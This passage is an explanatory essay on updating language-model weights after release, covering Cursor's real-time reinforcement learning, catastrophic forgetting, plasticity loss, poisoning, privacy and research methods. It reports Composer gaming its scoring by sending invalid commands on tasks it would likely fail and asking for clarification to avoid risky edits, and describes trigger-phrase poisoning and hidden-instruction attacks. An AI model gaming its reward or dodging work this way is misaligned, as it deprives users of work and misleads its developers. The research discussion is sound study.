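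Speed matters because the update is mathematically correct only for suggestions that came from the current weights. Once the weights change, the reactions Cursor has already collected are to an older model's suggestions, so the company has to deploy the new model to collect more. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, during which Tab would handle roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. So the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Tab therefore mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but a narrow lesson from so much experience.

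In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor uses the same approach for Composer, a much more capable model that writes and edits code as an agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into scores. The training software then calculates how to adjust all the weights. Cursor tests the new version for signs that it has got worse at anything important, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day.

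Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor measured these changes itself and did not report how many cycles produced them. The gains are modest, but repeating them every few weeks would improve a product considerably.

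Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor scored it. Cursor originally threw away any attempt in which Composer sent an invalid command to another program, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users to clarify their requests when an edit looked risky, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Composer would have edited code much less often if Cursor had not noticed and changed the scoring.

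The second problem resembles behavior that Cursor wanted from Tab. A score of zero for doing nothing teaches a suggestion tool to hold back unwanted suggestions, but it teaches an agent to avoid hard work. Because all users share the same weights, the next release spreads bad habits to everyone along with good ones. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each trick shows up as a fault that Cursor can fix. This worked in the two cases they describe, but the flattering version of GPT-4o was also trained partly on the reactions of real users, and many of those users liked it.

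### How close is this to "one learns, all know"?

Cursor's models come closer to the deployment reading of Hinton's claim than Claude or ChatGPT do. Cursor uses people's reactions to the work of many instances to update the weights, and within hours every new instance runs on the updated version. Each instance still runs on fixed weights while it works, as in any reinforcement learning, but the delay between updates is short enough that users would hardly notice it.

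However, the reactions carry far less information than the experience behind them. If a programmer tells Composer that its edit will break the company's billing system and explains why, the process Cursor describes can count the message as a dissatisfied follow-up. That lowers the score for the attempt and makes similar edits less likely, but the score doesn't include the explanation, which is the valuable part. The explanation stays in that conversation, or in a note if the programmer saves one.

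One person's reaction also has very little effect on the weights. Jackson and colleagues found the signal so noisy that they needed large batches of data to make progress. If a batch held a million attempts, each would have about a millionth of the influence on the update, so the update would mostly reflect what many users have in common. A lesson that came up once, in one company, would have almost no effect, however important it was.

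Cursor does not rely on the method for its largest improvements either. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that later version's improvements to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings on an independent index of coding agents. Rapid retraining looks more like a way to make smaller improvements between major versions than a replacement for them.

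Programming also suits the method unusually well, because users normally respond to a Composer edit within an hour and software can record whether they kept it. The solicitor may wait weeks for a client's reply, and she may never find out whether a different letter would have worked better. Cursor expects some of this difficulty as its agents take on longer tasks, with feedback that comes less often but applies to a finished piece of work.

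The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would suit lessons like the 21-day rule that are right for one firm but wrong for another. Each version would learn only from use within its own organisation, which produces a tiny fraction of the data Cursor now collects for each update. Because the signal is noisy and only large batches make it usable, such a model would probably learn a firm's habits slowly.

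## Why are weights not simply updated after release?

Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can keep training a model that people are already using. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke says the mechanics are easy because a developer only has to keep feeding new conversations into its existing training process. He thinks the hard part is making sure the model gets better rather than worse.

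Some obstacles to updating weights after release are scientific, because nobody yet knows a reliable method. Others are engineering problems, where a method exists but costs too much. Still others are matters of policy, because developers, customers or regulators would have reasons to refuse even a cheap method that worked.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new material. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it in 1989 with an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They taught a network the 17 sums that add 1 to a digit, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they taught it the 17 sums that add 2. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero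 by the fifteenth.

People also forget, but more gradually. Volunteers who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, lost the first set little by little. McCloskey and Cohen suspected that the network forgot so abruptly because it stores everything it has learned in a single set of weights, which is also what makes it useful.

A model with two weights can show how this happens. Suppose it is used to decide whether a solicitor's letter should give the client an extra week to reply. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where an output of 1 means "add a week" and 0 means "don't". The input x₁ is 1 for any letter with a deadline, and x₂ is 1 if a court has fixed the date. Both weights start at 0.

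Fact A is that an ordinary letter gets the extra week, so the answer for input (1, 0) is 1. Fact B is that a letter with a court date does not, so the answer for input (1, 1) is 0.

The loss is the same as for the one-weight model, so the gradient is again the error multiplied by the input. Training on A therefore changes only w₁, and it stops when the weights are (1, 0). The model then wrongly answers 1 for B. Both of B's inputs are 1, so training on B lowers both weights equally until the answer for B is 0, which happens at (0.5, −0.5).

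The model now answers 0.5 for A, so ordinary clients get half a week. The weights (1, −1) would fit both facts, giving 1 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B. Training on B alone never reaches those weights, because once B's answer is right the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

Rehearsal means training on old examples alongside new ones. Here the model alternates between the two facts, learning each completely before it returns to the other:

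| Training | Weights | Answer for A (should be 1) | Answer for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B again | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A again | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B again | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |
| After many rounds | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error. Training on both facts in the same step also leads to (1, −1), because that is the only point where neither fact produces a gradient.

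The damage to A comes from the overlap between the two inputs. To measure the overlap, multiply the inputs place by place and add up the results: 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. If the model's answer to B is too high by e, learning B completely changes its answer to A by

−e × (overlap of A and B) / (overlap of B with itself) = −1 × 1/2 = −0.5

If the court letter's input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero, and learning about court letters could not have affected A. But the model would also have learned nothing about court letters from ordinary ones. After learning A, it predicted that court letters get an extra week too, which would have been reasonable if no exception existed. French describes networks whose internal patterns overlapped less, and these forgot less but handled new examples worse.

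### Forgetting in language models

Small language models behave much like the toy. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 2 million weights on four tasks involving digits, such as adding numbers and sorting digits, one after another. With ordinary training, each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones, but with rehearsal it lost none. The researchers didn't need to store the old examples, because a frozen copy of the model could generate them before each new task.

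Studies differ on whether larger models forget more when they are trained further. An earlier study by Luo and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning cut scores on the MMLU exam by about 10%, and that bigger models forgot more. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training that developers use. They compared answers question by question, because a model that loses 50 right answers and gains 50 others keeps the same average. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and bigger models usually forgot less.

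There were exceptions. Some kinds of training made the models lose noticeably more of their knowledge of culture and facts, and models trained on a narrow set of programming problems forgot a lot in all areas. Some of this was a change in how the models answered more than a loss of knowledge. A model specialised for code might answer a question about a US president and then add a block of code, which made its answer hard to score.

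Each token has its own row of output weights, which the model uses to score that token as the next one. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the rows of tokens that the new text rarely used. A plausible reason is that training on English letters keeps lowering the scores of Korean tokens, for example, and there is no Korean text to raise them again. Slowing changes to the output weights during training removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the tests that ran stably, while repairing the rows afterwards recovered less than 5%.

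Rehearsal is also limited by a model's capacity. Marek and colleagues trained one small model on 17,000 tokens of text per weight and then taught it more Spanish. Even with rehearsal, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved without this loss. The limit matters for the small models that companies now train on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, but probably less for the largest ones, since Toby Ord's estimates for GPT-4 come to about ten.

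Long sequences of updates remain difficult. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught models facts in successive batches. After five later batches, a model kept 19.3% of what it had learned from the first batch, or 84.8% with rehearsal. Training on all 3,000 facts at once gave 61.2% recall. The sequence with rehearsal reached about half of that, and the sequence without it about a fifth. Rehearsal can therefore prevent most of the forgetting with extra training, but it does not yet make a series of updates as good as one large training run.

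According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), developers who have a lot of new data most often discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also get worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. They trained a network to tell one pair apart, such as cats and houses, then another equally hard pair, and so on. On early pairs the network got up to 88% of new pictures right. By the 2,000th pair it did little or no better than a linear network, a far simpler model.

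A simulated robot ant fared even worse. With the standard training method, its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, hardly responding to any input. Training does little to units that contribute nothing, so they tend to stay dormant. Resetting a tiny share of little-used units at each step prevented the decline, so the problem is not built into neural networks.

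These were not language models, and Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of large ones would cost too much. Two years later one of them, Hernandez-Garcia, studied smaller language models with Figliolia and Millidge in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every rotation they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

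The larger models at first got better at picking up Vietnamese, and then every model got worse. The smallest began to decline after the first rotation and the one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point where the decline starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. According to the formula, the decline comes at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and at 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This roughly agrees with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent sign of trouble.

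For a model with a trillion weights, the same formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, roughly fifty times what GPT-4 was probably trained on. This figure is only suggestive, because such a model is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one tested. But it gives no reason to think that loss of plasticity is what stops companies from updating their biggest models today. The measured effect was also small.

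Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not find what caused the models to lose their ability to learn. Weights grew and units went dormant in many of the models, but neither change reliably tracked the decline. This obstacle is therefore a scientific problem. Erasing the weights restores the ability to learn but also removes what the model knew, and in the small language model tested in *FIRE* (2026), the loss outweighed the gain.

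Liu and colleagues saw a steeper drop with their sequences of facts. Recall of newly taught material fell from 0.761 for the first batch to 0.376 by the end of a series of six. However, their method lets each weight move only within a narrow range, which fills up as updates accumulate, so the drop may reflect the method more than language models in general.

### How little one example teaches

The solicitor's assistant learned the 21-day rule from one correction in its context, but putting the same rule into the weights takes many more examples.

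The two-weight model shows part of the reason. If it learns fact A with a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it needs 22 repetitions to get within 10% of the right answer. At a rate of 0.01 it needs 230. At a rate of 1 it would learn the fact in a single step, but one mistaken example could then overwrite it just as quickly. Marek and colleagues found the same tradeoff in real language models, where lower rates reduced forgetting, up to a point, but required proportionally more steps.

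Repeating a sentence in training isn't enough to teach a model a fact, because the model may learn the wording without being able to use the fact. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A. Developers can avoid this by training on many rewordings of each fact, but that multiplies the amount of text needed.

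Skills and familiarity are even harder to add by updating weights. Goedecke recalls that in 2023 programmers expected to fine-tune models on their own code and get an assistant that understood it. The idea was largely abandoned, and he thinks this was because it didn't work. He admits his evidence is thin, since companies seldom publish their failures. But he reasonably doubts that automatic fine-tuning could teach a model a codebase if deliberate fine-tuning can't.

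### Experience without marks

Training data comes with a right answer or a score, but the work a model does after release usually doesn't. The solicitor may send out a draft unchanged because it was good or because she was in a hurry. She may rewrite a paragraph because she spotted an error or just because she prefers her own style.

If a user's reaction correctly shows which of two drafts is better 60% of the time, a developer needs about 100 reactions to be reasonably sure of the answer, by the usual standard of two standard deviations. If the reaction is right 52% of the time, the developer needs about 2,500. Cursor can collect that many in minutes, but a law firm may not write 2,500 letters of one kind in a decade.

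More customers would supply more data, so this is partly an engineering problem. But the lessons particular to one firm would be lost, as with Cursor's large batches. How to learn reliably from a few ambiguous reactions is an open scientific question.

### Poisoning and privacy

Anyone who can talk to a model that learns from its users can try to teach it something harmful. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Goedecke worries about a less obvious attack. Today, someone who hides instructions in a web page has to hope that an agent with the right access reads them. If the agent's weights were updated from the page, the attacker could teach it a harmful habit and wait until a model with that habit was handling payments.

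The amount of poison needed may be small. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger one was trained on over 20 times as much text. Gibberish is a mild harm, and nobody knows whether subtler harms would take as few documents.

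Training on confidential material is a problem even when no one is attacking. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by querying it. If weights shared by every customer were trained on a client's information, a stranger might extract it the same way. The solicitor can delete a note, but there is no simple way to remove one client's information from a trillion weights. Better methods may reduce the risk, but whether to accept the remaining risk is a policy decision, and most businesses have already chosen to keep their data out of training.

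### Separate weights for each customer

Giving each firm its own weights would solve much of the privacy problem and the problem of rules that differ between firms, but sharing weights makes a model cheap to run. Suppose 1,000 firms each keep a model busy for 1% of the day. If they share weights, ten copies could in principle do all the work. With separate weights, the developer must either hold 1,000 copies in memory, each idle 99% of the time, or load a firm's weights whenever someone there sends a message. Running a LoRA adapter for each firm on top of one shared model would avoid most of the expense.

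Anything a model had learned in its weights would also be hard to transfer to a new model. Goedecke imagines a model that has spent six months learning a company's code when the model's developer releases a better one. An adapter might not fit the new model, so the company would have to choose between the better model and everything the old one had learned. With new versions arriving about every two months, it would face that choice several times a year. Written notes avoid this problem because the next model can read them.

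### Testing every new version

Liu and colleagues think the main drawback of updating a model in use is losing its certification, not the computing time. Between release and retirement, a model builds up test scores, safety reviews, checks by the businesses that depend on it and sometimes outside approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. Their method allows the original weights to be recovered exactly, but they do not claim that the old test results hold for the updated model.

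Cursor's automatic checks suit a code editor, where a bad version of the model may last only a few hours. Specialists who spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave can't review a new version every five hours. Giving each customer separate weights would also create thousands of models to review.

Better automatic tests would help, but regulation will also matter. The European Union's AI Act will require a new formal assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Systems that keep learning are exempt only for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, which is hard to do when a system learns from whatever it encounters in use.

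### Choosing what to learn

Some researchers think the field has spent too long on forgetting. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers already train language models in stages on very different material, from web pages to conversations to scored problems. This would fail if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the one before. Size is part of the explanation, because the gradients of different tasks overlap less in wider networks, so learning one task interferes less with another.

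The author thinks the weak point is now cumulative learning, in which each lesson makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up another quickly, and may then understand the old ones better. A language model can often learn a new task in its context, but there is no general method for making that learning help with later tasks.

The solicitor's correction shows why, because it could mean that this client gets 21 days, that the firm gives everyone 21 days, or that solicitors in general like longer deadlines. The corrected letter fits all three, and a gradient update includes no step for checking which she meant. A new trainee would probably guess right, or ask her. Goedecke similarly complains that training still needs people to notice when it goes wrong and step in, and that a model that learned on its own would have nobody to do that.

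The argument goes too far if it treats forgetting as solved. Engineers plan, mix and check the training stages that developers use, whereas a model learning from its work would go through a long run of narrow updates. Harmon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues still found heavy forgetting under those conditions. Rehearsal can prevent most of it, at a cost a developer can estimate. There is no comparable remedy for picking the wrong lesson, so choosing what to learn does look like the harder scientific problem.

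Even rehearsal depends on the choice. It saved fact A in the two-weight model because A was still true. If the firm had stopped giving anyone an extra week, and the court letter was the first example of the new policy, the right answer for A would be 0, and rehearsing the old answer would preserve a mistake.

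## Which methods let a model's weights change after release, and how well do they work?

Researchers have tried four main ways around these obstacles. A model can write its own training text, which turns one fact into many examples. Developers can confine each update to a small share of the weights. They can also design a model so that only some of its weights change during use, or train a model on comments about its own attempts. Many experiments combine two or more of these methods.

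Other instances of a model benefit from an update only if they run on the updated weights, and several of these methods change the weights for only one customer or even one conversation.

### Text the model writes for itself

A model needs to be trained on a fact in many forms before it can use the fact, and it can write most of those forms itself. Given the note "Firm gives clients 21 days to reply", it might add that a letter dated 1 March should ask for a reply by 22 March, and that a 14-day deadline in one of the firm's letters is a mistake. The developer then fine-tunes the model on all three statements.

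SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trains a model to write this kind of text well. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. Software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for the same passage and the software tests each one separately. Further training makes the model more likely to write lists like the one that helped most.

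The model in the main experiment had 7 billion weights. The passages came from SQuAD, a set of questions about short extracts from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's own list | 39.7 | 41.0 |
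| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's list | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Fine-tuning on lists written by the untrained model helped in both tests. The outer loop then added 7.3 points for a single passage but only 2.8 for 200 passages, so with more material most of the gain came from having the model restate what it read. Even the best score was below 50%, although the model understands these passages well when they are in its context.

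In both columns, the software trained the model on all 200 passages at once, so neither tests learning from a stream of lessons. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The method is also slow. Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the software has to fine-tune the model and then question it. A round of the outer loop used 50 passages with five lists each, and one machine running those 250 tests in turn would take two to three hours.

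SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and a solicitor's daily work does not produce them. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. But if it misread the passage, the same mistake would probably appear in both the training text and the test.

A model could in principle change itself in many ways besides writing its own training text. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any program that changes a system to make it better at a task, including one that changes the software around the model. In both that study and SEAL, however, the model could choose only its training data and a few training settings.

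### Learning overnight

Consolidation moves knowledge from the context or from notes into the weights. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, tested a version that could run nightly. A programmer works with an assistant all day, and the assistant keeps what it learns in its context. Overnight, a second model extracts facts from the conversations and writes about 20 short exchanges per fact in which a user asks something and the assistant answers correctly. The system then trains a LoRA adapter on these exchanges. In the morning, the assistant starts with an empty context and the new adapter.

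The researchers compared this with repeated compaction, using an assistant with 7 billion weights and ten simulated conversations about software projects, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long. In the compaction test, they replaced the conversation with a summary a sixth as long, then added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. After three such cycles, the model answered questions about the original conversation. The table shows the percentage it got right.

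| What the model had | All 1,146 questions | User's preferences | Corrected mistakes | Project facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8 | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Summary after three compactions, plus the latest work | 36.8 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| Adapter only | 80.4 | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 |
| The whole original conversation | 90.1 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 |

Most of the loss from compaction came in the first cycle, when the score fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. Summaries kept general preferences fairly well but dropped details such as a configuration value or the name of a function that doesn't exist. The adapter kept most of the preferences and most of the details.

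This comparison probably overstates the advantage of weights over text. Compaction worked from a summary of a summary, while consolidation used the full transcripts. Each adapter learned from about 920 extracted facts. A plain list of those facts might take 30,000 tokens, which would fit easily into a current context window, but the researchers did not test the model with that list. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, the training exchanges and the test questions, and also marked the answers, so the training text probably resembled the test. And a model that can state a programmer's naming convention may not follow it when writing code.

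The method avoids forgetting by training a fresh adapter on all the conversations so far in each cycle. Retention stayed at 80% to 82% through the three cycles, but training time grows with every conversation. Training on four conversations took 1.5 hours on a data-centre chip and 8.2 hours on a high-end home graphics card, so the home card already needed a full night. At the same rate, the data-centre chip would need about eight hours for 21 conversations. Updating the previous adapter instead would take less computation, but it would bring back forgetting.

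The researchers estimate the cost at about $5 per user per night on rented hardware. They did not measure whether the adapter made the model worse at other tasks or less likely to refuse harmful requests. The update helps only the person whose conversations went into it.

### Sleep with added weights

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, proposes a more ambitious version that gives the model extra weights to hold what it learns. The method starts from a model whose blocks of weights change at different speeds. Fast blocks pick up recent material, and slow blocks keep it longer. Before new learning overwrites a fast block, the model stops taking input and copies the block's knowledge into the slower block next to it.

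To copy the fast block's contents, the software adds a small group of new weights to the slower block. It then trains only those weights until the model, with its fast block overwritten, gives the same answers as before. The model generates the training text itself, so no stored data is needed. The older weights in the slower block do not change, so the copying cannot damage what they hold.

The next step, called dreaming, works much like SEAL. The model writes training text, and the software rewards text that improves the model's score. While writing, the model also uses some randomly chosen weights. The researchers hope this will connect subjects that the model would otherwise keep apart.

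On SEAL's own test, the best version of the method scored 48.9% with one passage and 46.2% with 200, against 46.7% and 43.2% for SEAL. Without dreaming, the scores were 35.7% and 36.2%, so self-written text again accounts for most of the gain. On SEAL's ARC test, in which a model has to find the rule behind a puzzle from a few examples, the method succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%. SEAL's figure represents 29 successes in 40 attempts at eight puzzles. If the new method also made 40 attempts, it succeeded 32 times.

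In the test closest to continual learning, models learned to translate from Kalamang and Manchu, two languages absent from their training, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost nearly all its gains, while one with three stages of consolidation scored nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

However, two languages make a very short stream. The slowest block must keep growing because it has no slower block to pass its knowledge to. For practical reasons, the researchers suggest building in all the extra weights from the start and switching some on at each sleep, which limits how much the model can learn before it runs out of spare weights.

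### A few weights at a time

A LoRA adapter adds a correction to the original weights. Suppose a layer has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. The correction is a table of the same size, but the software calculates it by multiplying together a table of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. The developer therefore trains only 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original number. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

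But the correction applies to every input, so training on deadlines can still disturb answers about chemistry. In the two-weight model, learning the rule about court letters damaged the rule about ordinary letters because both depended on w₁. An update would do less harm if it changed only weights that other knowledge rarely depends on.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a model that allows this. It has 1.3 billion weights, and a memory of a million slots takes the place of one of its layers. For each token, the model finds the few slots that match best and uses the numbers stored there. Training changes only the slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. The researchers give each slot a score:

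share of the new text's lookups × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text that the researchers ran through the model beforehand (1,000), and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose the model makes 100,000 lookups while processing the new text. One slot accounts for 500 of them but was also used in 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches, perhaps because it helps with grammar. Its score is 0.005 × ln(1001/1000), or about 0.000005. Another slot accounts for 100 lookups but was used in only nine ordinary batches, so its score is 0.001 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.0046. That is roughly 900 times higher, so the second slot gets the update and the first doesn't change.

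In the main experiment, the researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with many paraphrases of each. They then checked how much it had forgotten by asking general questions from a different set. Its score on these fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with sparse memory. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory as with the other two methods.

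These percentages start from a low base, because a model this small can answer few of the general questions. Even under settings too gentle to teach it anything, the ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1. Still, the difference between the methods is large, and the researchers found it across a wide range of settings. The choice of slots also mattered, as the model forgot much more when they updated every slot that the new text used.

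Most existing models have no such memory, so a developer cannot apply this method to them directly. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added one to a finished model of 0.5 billion weights by replacing three of its layers. The replacement damaged the model at first, so they trained the new memory on ordinary conversations before teaching it any facts. The model then learned quickly from sparse updates, which harmed its arithmetic less than fine-tuning all the weights did. They also tried another rule for choosing slots, which worked better on one set of facts and worse on another, so the best rule seems to depend on the material.

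Both studies taught models only facts. Lin and colleagues point out that developers can already have a model look up facts in stored documents. They want models that get better at programming with experience, where looking things up helps less, but they have not tested this.

Another approach changes many weights, but only very slightly. Liu and colleagues worked with models whose developers had rounded each weight to one of 16 values to save space. Many different weights round to the same value, so the method can store new knowledge in small changes that don't affect the rounded weights. Rounding again restores the released model exactly, and an operator can remove a lesson by subtracting the changes that store it.

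The method taught several released models 83% to 99% of a set of real facts, and the models could combine two separately taught facts to answer a question. The weights eventually run out of room to move, so the researchers periodically rounded the updated weights into a new version and started again. Models with 8 billion weights learned six batches of facts this way, with rehearsal, and kept at least 92.8% of what they had first learned from each earlier batch. But the models lost some general ability. Over a full cycle, their score on HellaSwag, the test of choosing sensible endings, dropped by 13.7 points, and 8.2 of those points were lost after the first batch.

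### Weights that change as the model reads

Standard models handle a long text by comparing each new token with every earlier one. This lets them use exact details, but the computation per token rises with the length of the text. Some newer designs let the model update its weights to store information from the text as it reads, so it doesn't have to look back at all of it.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of update as ordinary training. The model predicts the text it is reading, and after every 1,000 tokens the software moves the weights one step using the average gradient of the errors. A 128,000-token text produces 128 steps. The model can also look back directly at the last 8,000 tokens. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network change, and a fixed set next to them protects what the model knew before.

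This works badly if the starting weights come from ordinary training, which looks for the weights that are best if they never change. Tandon and colleagues instead use meta-learning, which looks for the starting weights that are best once the model has learned from the text. The one-weight model shows how different the two sets of starting weights can be. Suppose half of all documents repeat the example x = 1, y = 3 and the other half repeat x = 2, y = 2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the model learns from the first example in a document and then predicts the next one.

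| Starting weight | Learning while reading | Loss, first kind | Loss, second kind | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 1.4 | One step | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2.6 | None | 0.08 | 5.12 | 2.60 |
| 2.6 | One step | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The best fixed weight is still 1.4. But a single learning step removes most of the error on documents of the second kind, because their larger input makes the gradient larger. So the best starting weight for a model that will learn is 2.6, which is close to the answer for the documents it learns from slowly but would be a very poor choice without learning. In a small test by Tandon and colleagues, a learning model with an ordinary start did only slightly better than a model with no memory of earlier tokens, while one with a meta-learned start came close to a standard model.

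The researchers then trained models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens. The new design benefited as much from longer texts as a standard model did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. Other designs with constant computation per token fell behind as texts got longer. The researchers do not expect the model to recall every detail, because it compresses what it reads, so it may lose details such as the exact deadline in a solicitor's letter.

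Titans, an earlier design from Google, also learns as it reads, but it trains a small network inside the model on a separate task. Each token provides a key and a value, and the network learns to produce the value from the key by reducing the squared difference between its output and the value. Tandon and colleagues tested a design based on the same principle in models with 760 million weights. It lowered the loss from 2.827 to 2.818, while training on predicting the text itself lowered it to 2.805.

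*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from one changing part to several that change at different speeds. For example, one block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. When the fast block loses some knowledge, the slow one may still have it, so the model can partly recover it. The later sleep method is based on the paper's model, HOPE.

With consolidation from the later sleep method, HOPE scored almost perfectly on BABILong, a test of finding and combining facts scattered through texts of up to 10 million tokens. But HOPE had been fine-tuned for this test, and the large models it was compared with, including GPT-4, had not. Learning to sort texts into an expanding list of categories is closer to continual learning, and HOPE did better at this than several older methods. The models in the category tests had 3 and 8 billion weights.

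The main limitation of learning while reading is that what the model learns "does not persist once the current context is removed", as Behrouz and colleagues write in *Nested Learning*. They therefore argue that it is really a form of in-context learning. Titans and the method of Tandon and colleagues both start each new text from the same weights. If the solicitor's assistant learned the 21-day rule this way, the rule would be in its weights during the conversation but lost at the end.

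A developer could save the changed weights for the next conversation, but that would bring back the problems of forgetting, privacy and separate weights for each customer. It also would not pool what the instances learned, because two instances that read different texts end up with different weights, and these methods do not merge them.

### Learning from comments

Cursor's process can reduce a user's comment to a score, whereas self-distillation trains on the comment itself. Distillation means training one model to match another model's predictions. In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, but only the copy being matched has the comment in its context.

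Suppose the assistant drafts "Please reply within 14 days", and the solicitor comments that the firm allows 21. The software runs the model on the draft twice, without the comment and with it, and compares the predictions for each word. At the number, they might be:

| Next word | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 90% | 3% |
| 21 | 2% | 95% |
| Anything else | 8% | 2% |

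Training then adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions without the comment move closer to its predictions with it. Predictions for the rest of the letter hardly change, because the comment barely affects them. Training on a bad score would instead make every word of the draft less likely, including the good ones.

The comment also provides more information than a score. At that one word, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, is about 5 bits, whereas a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit for the whole letter. In January 2026, Jonas Hübotter and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), for tasks where the model receives more than a score, such as the error message from a failed program.

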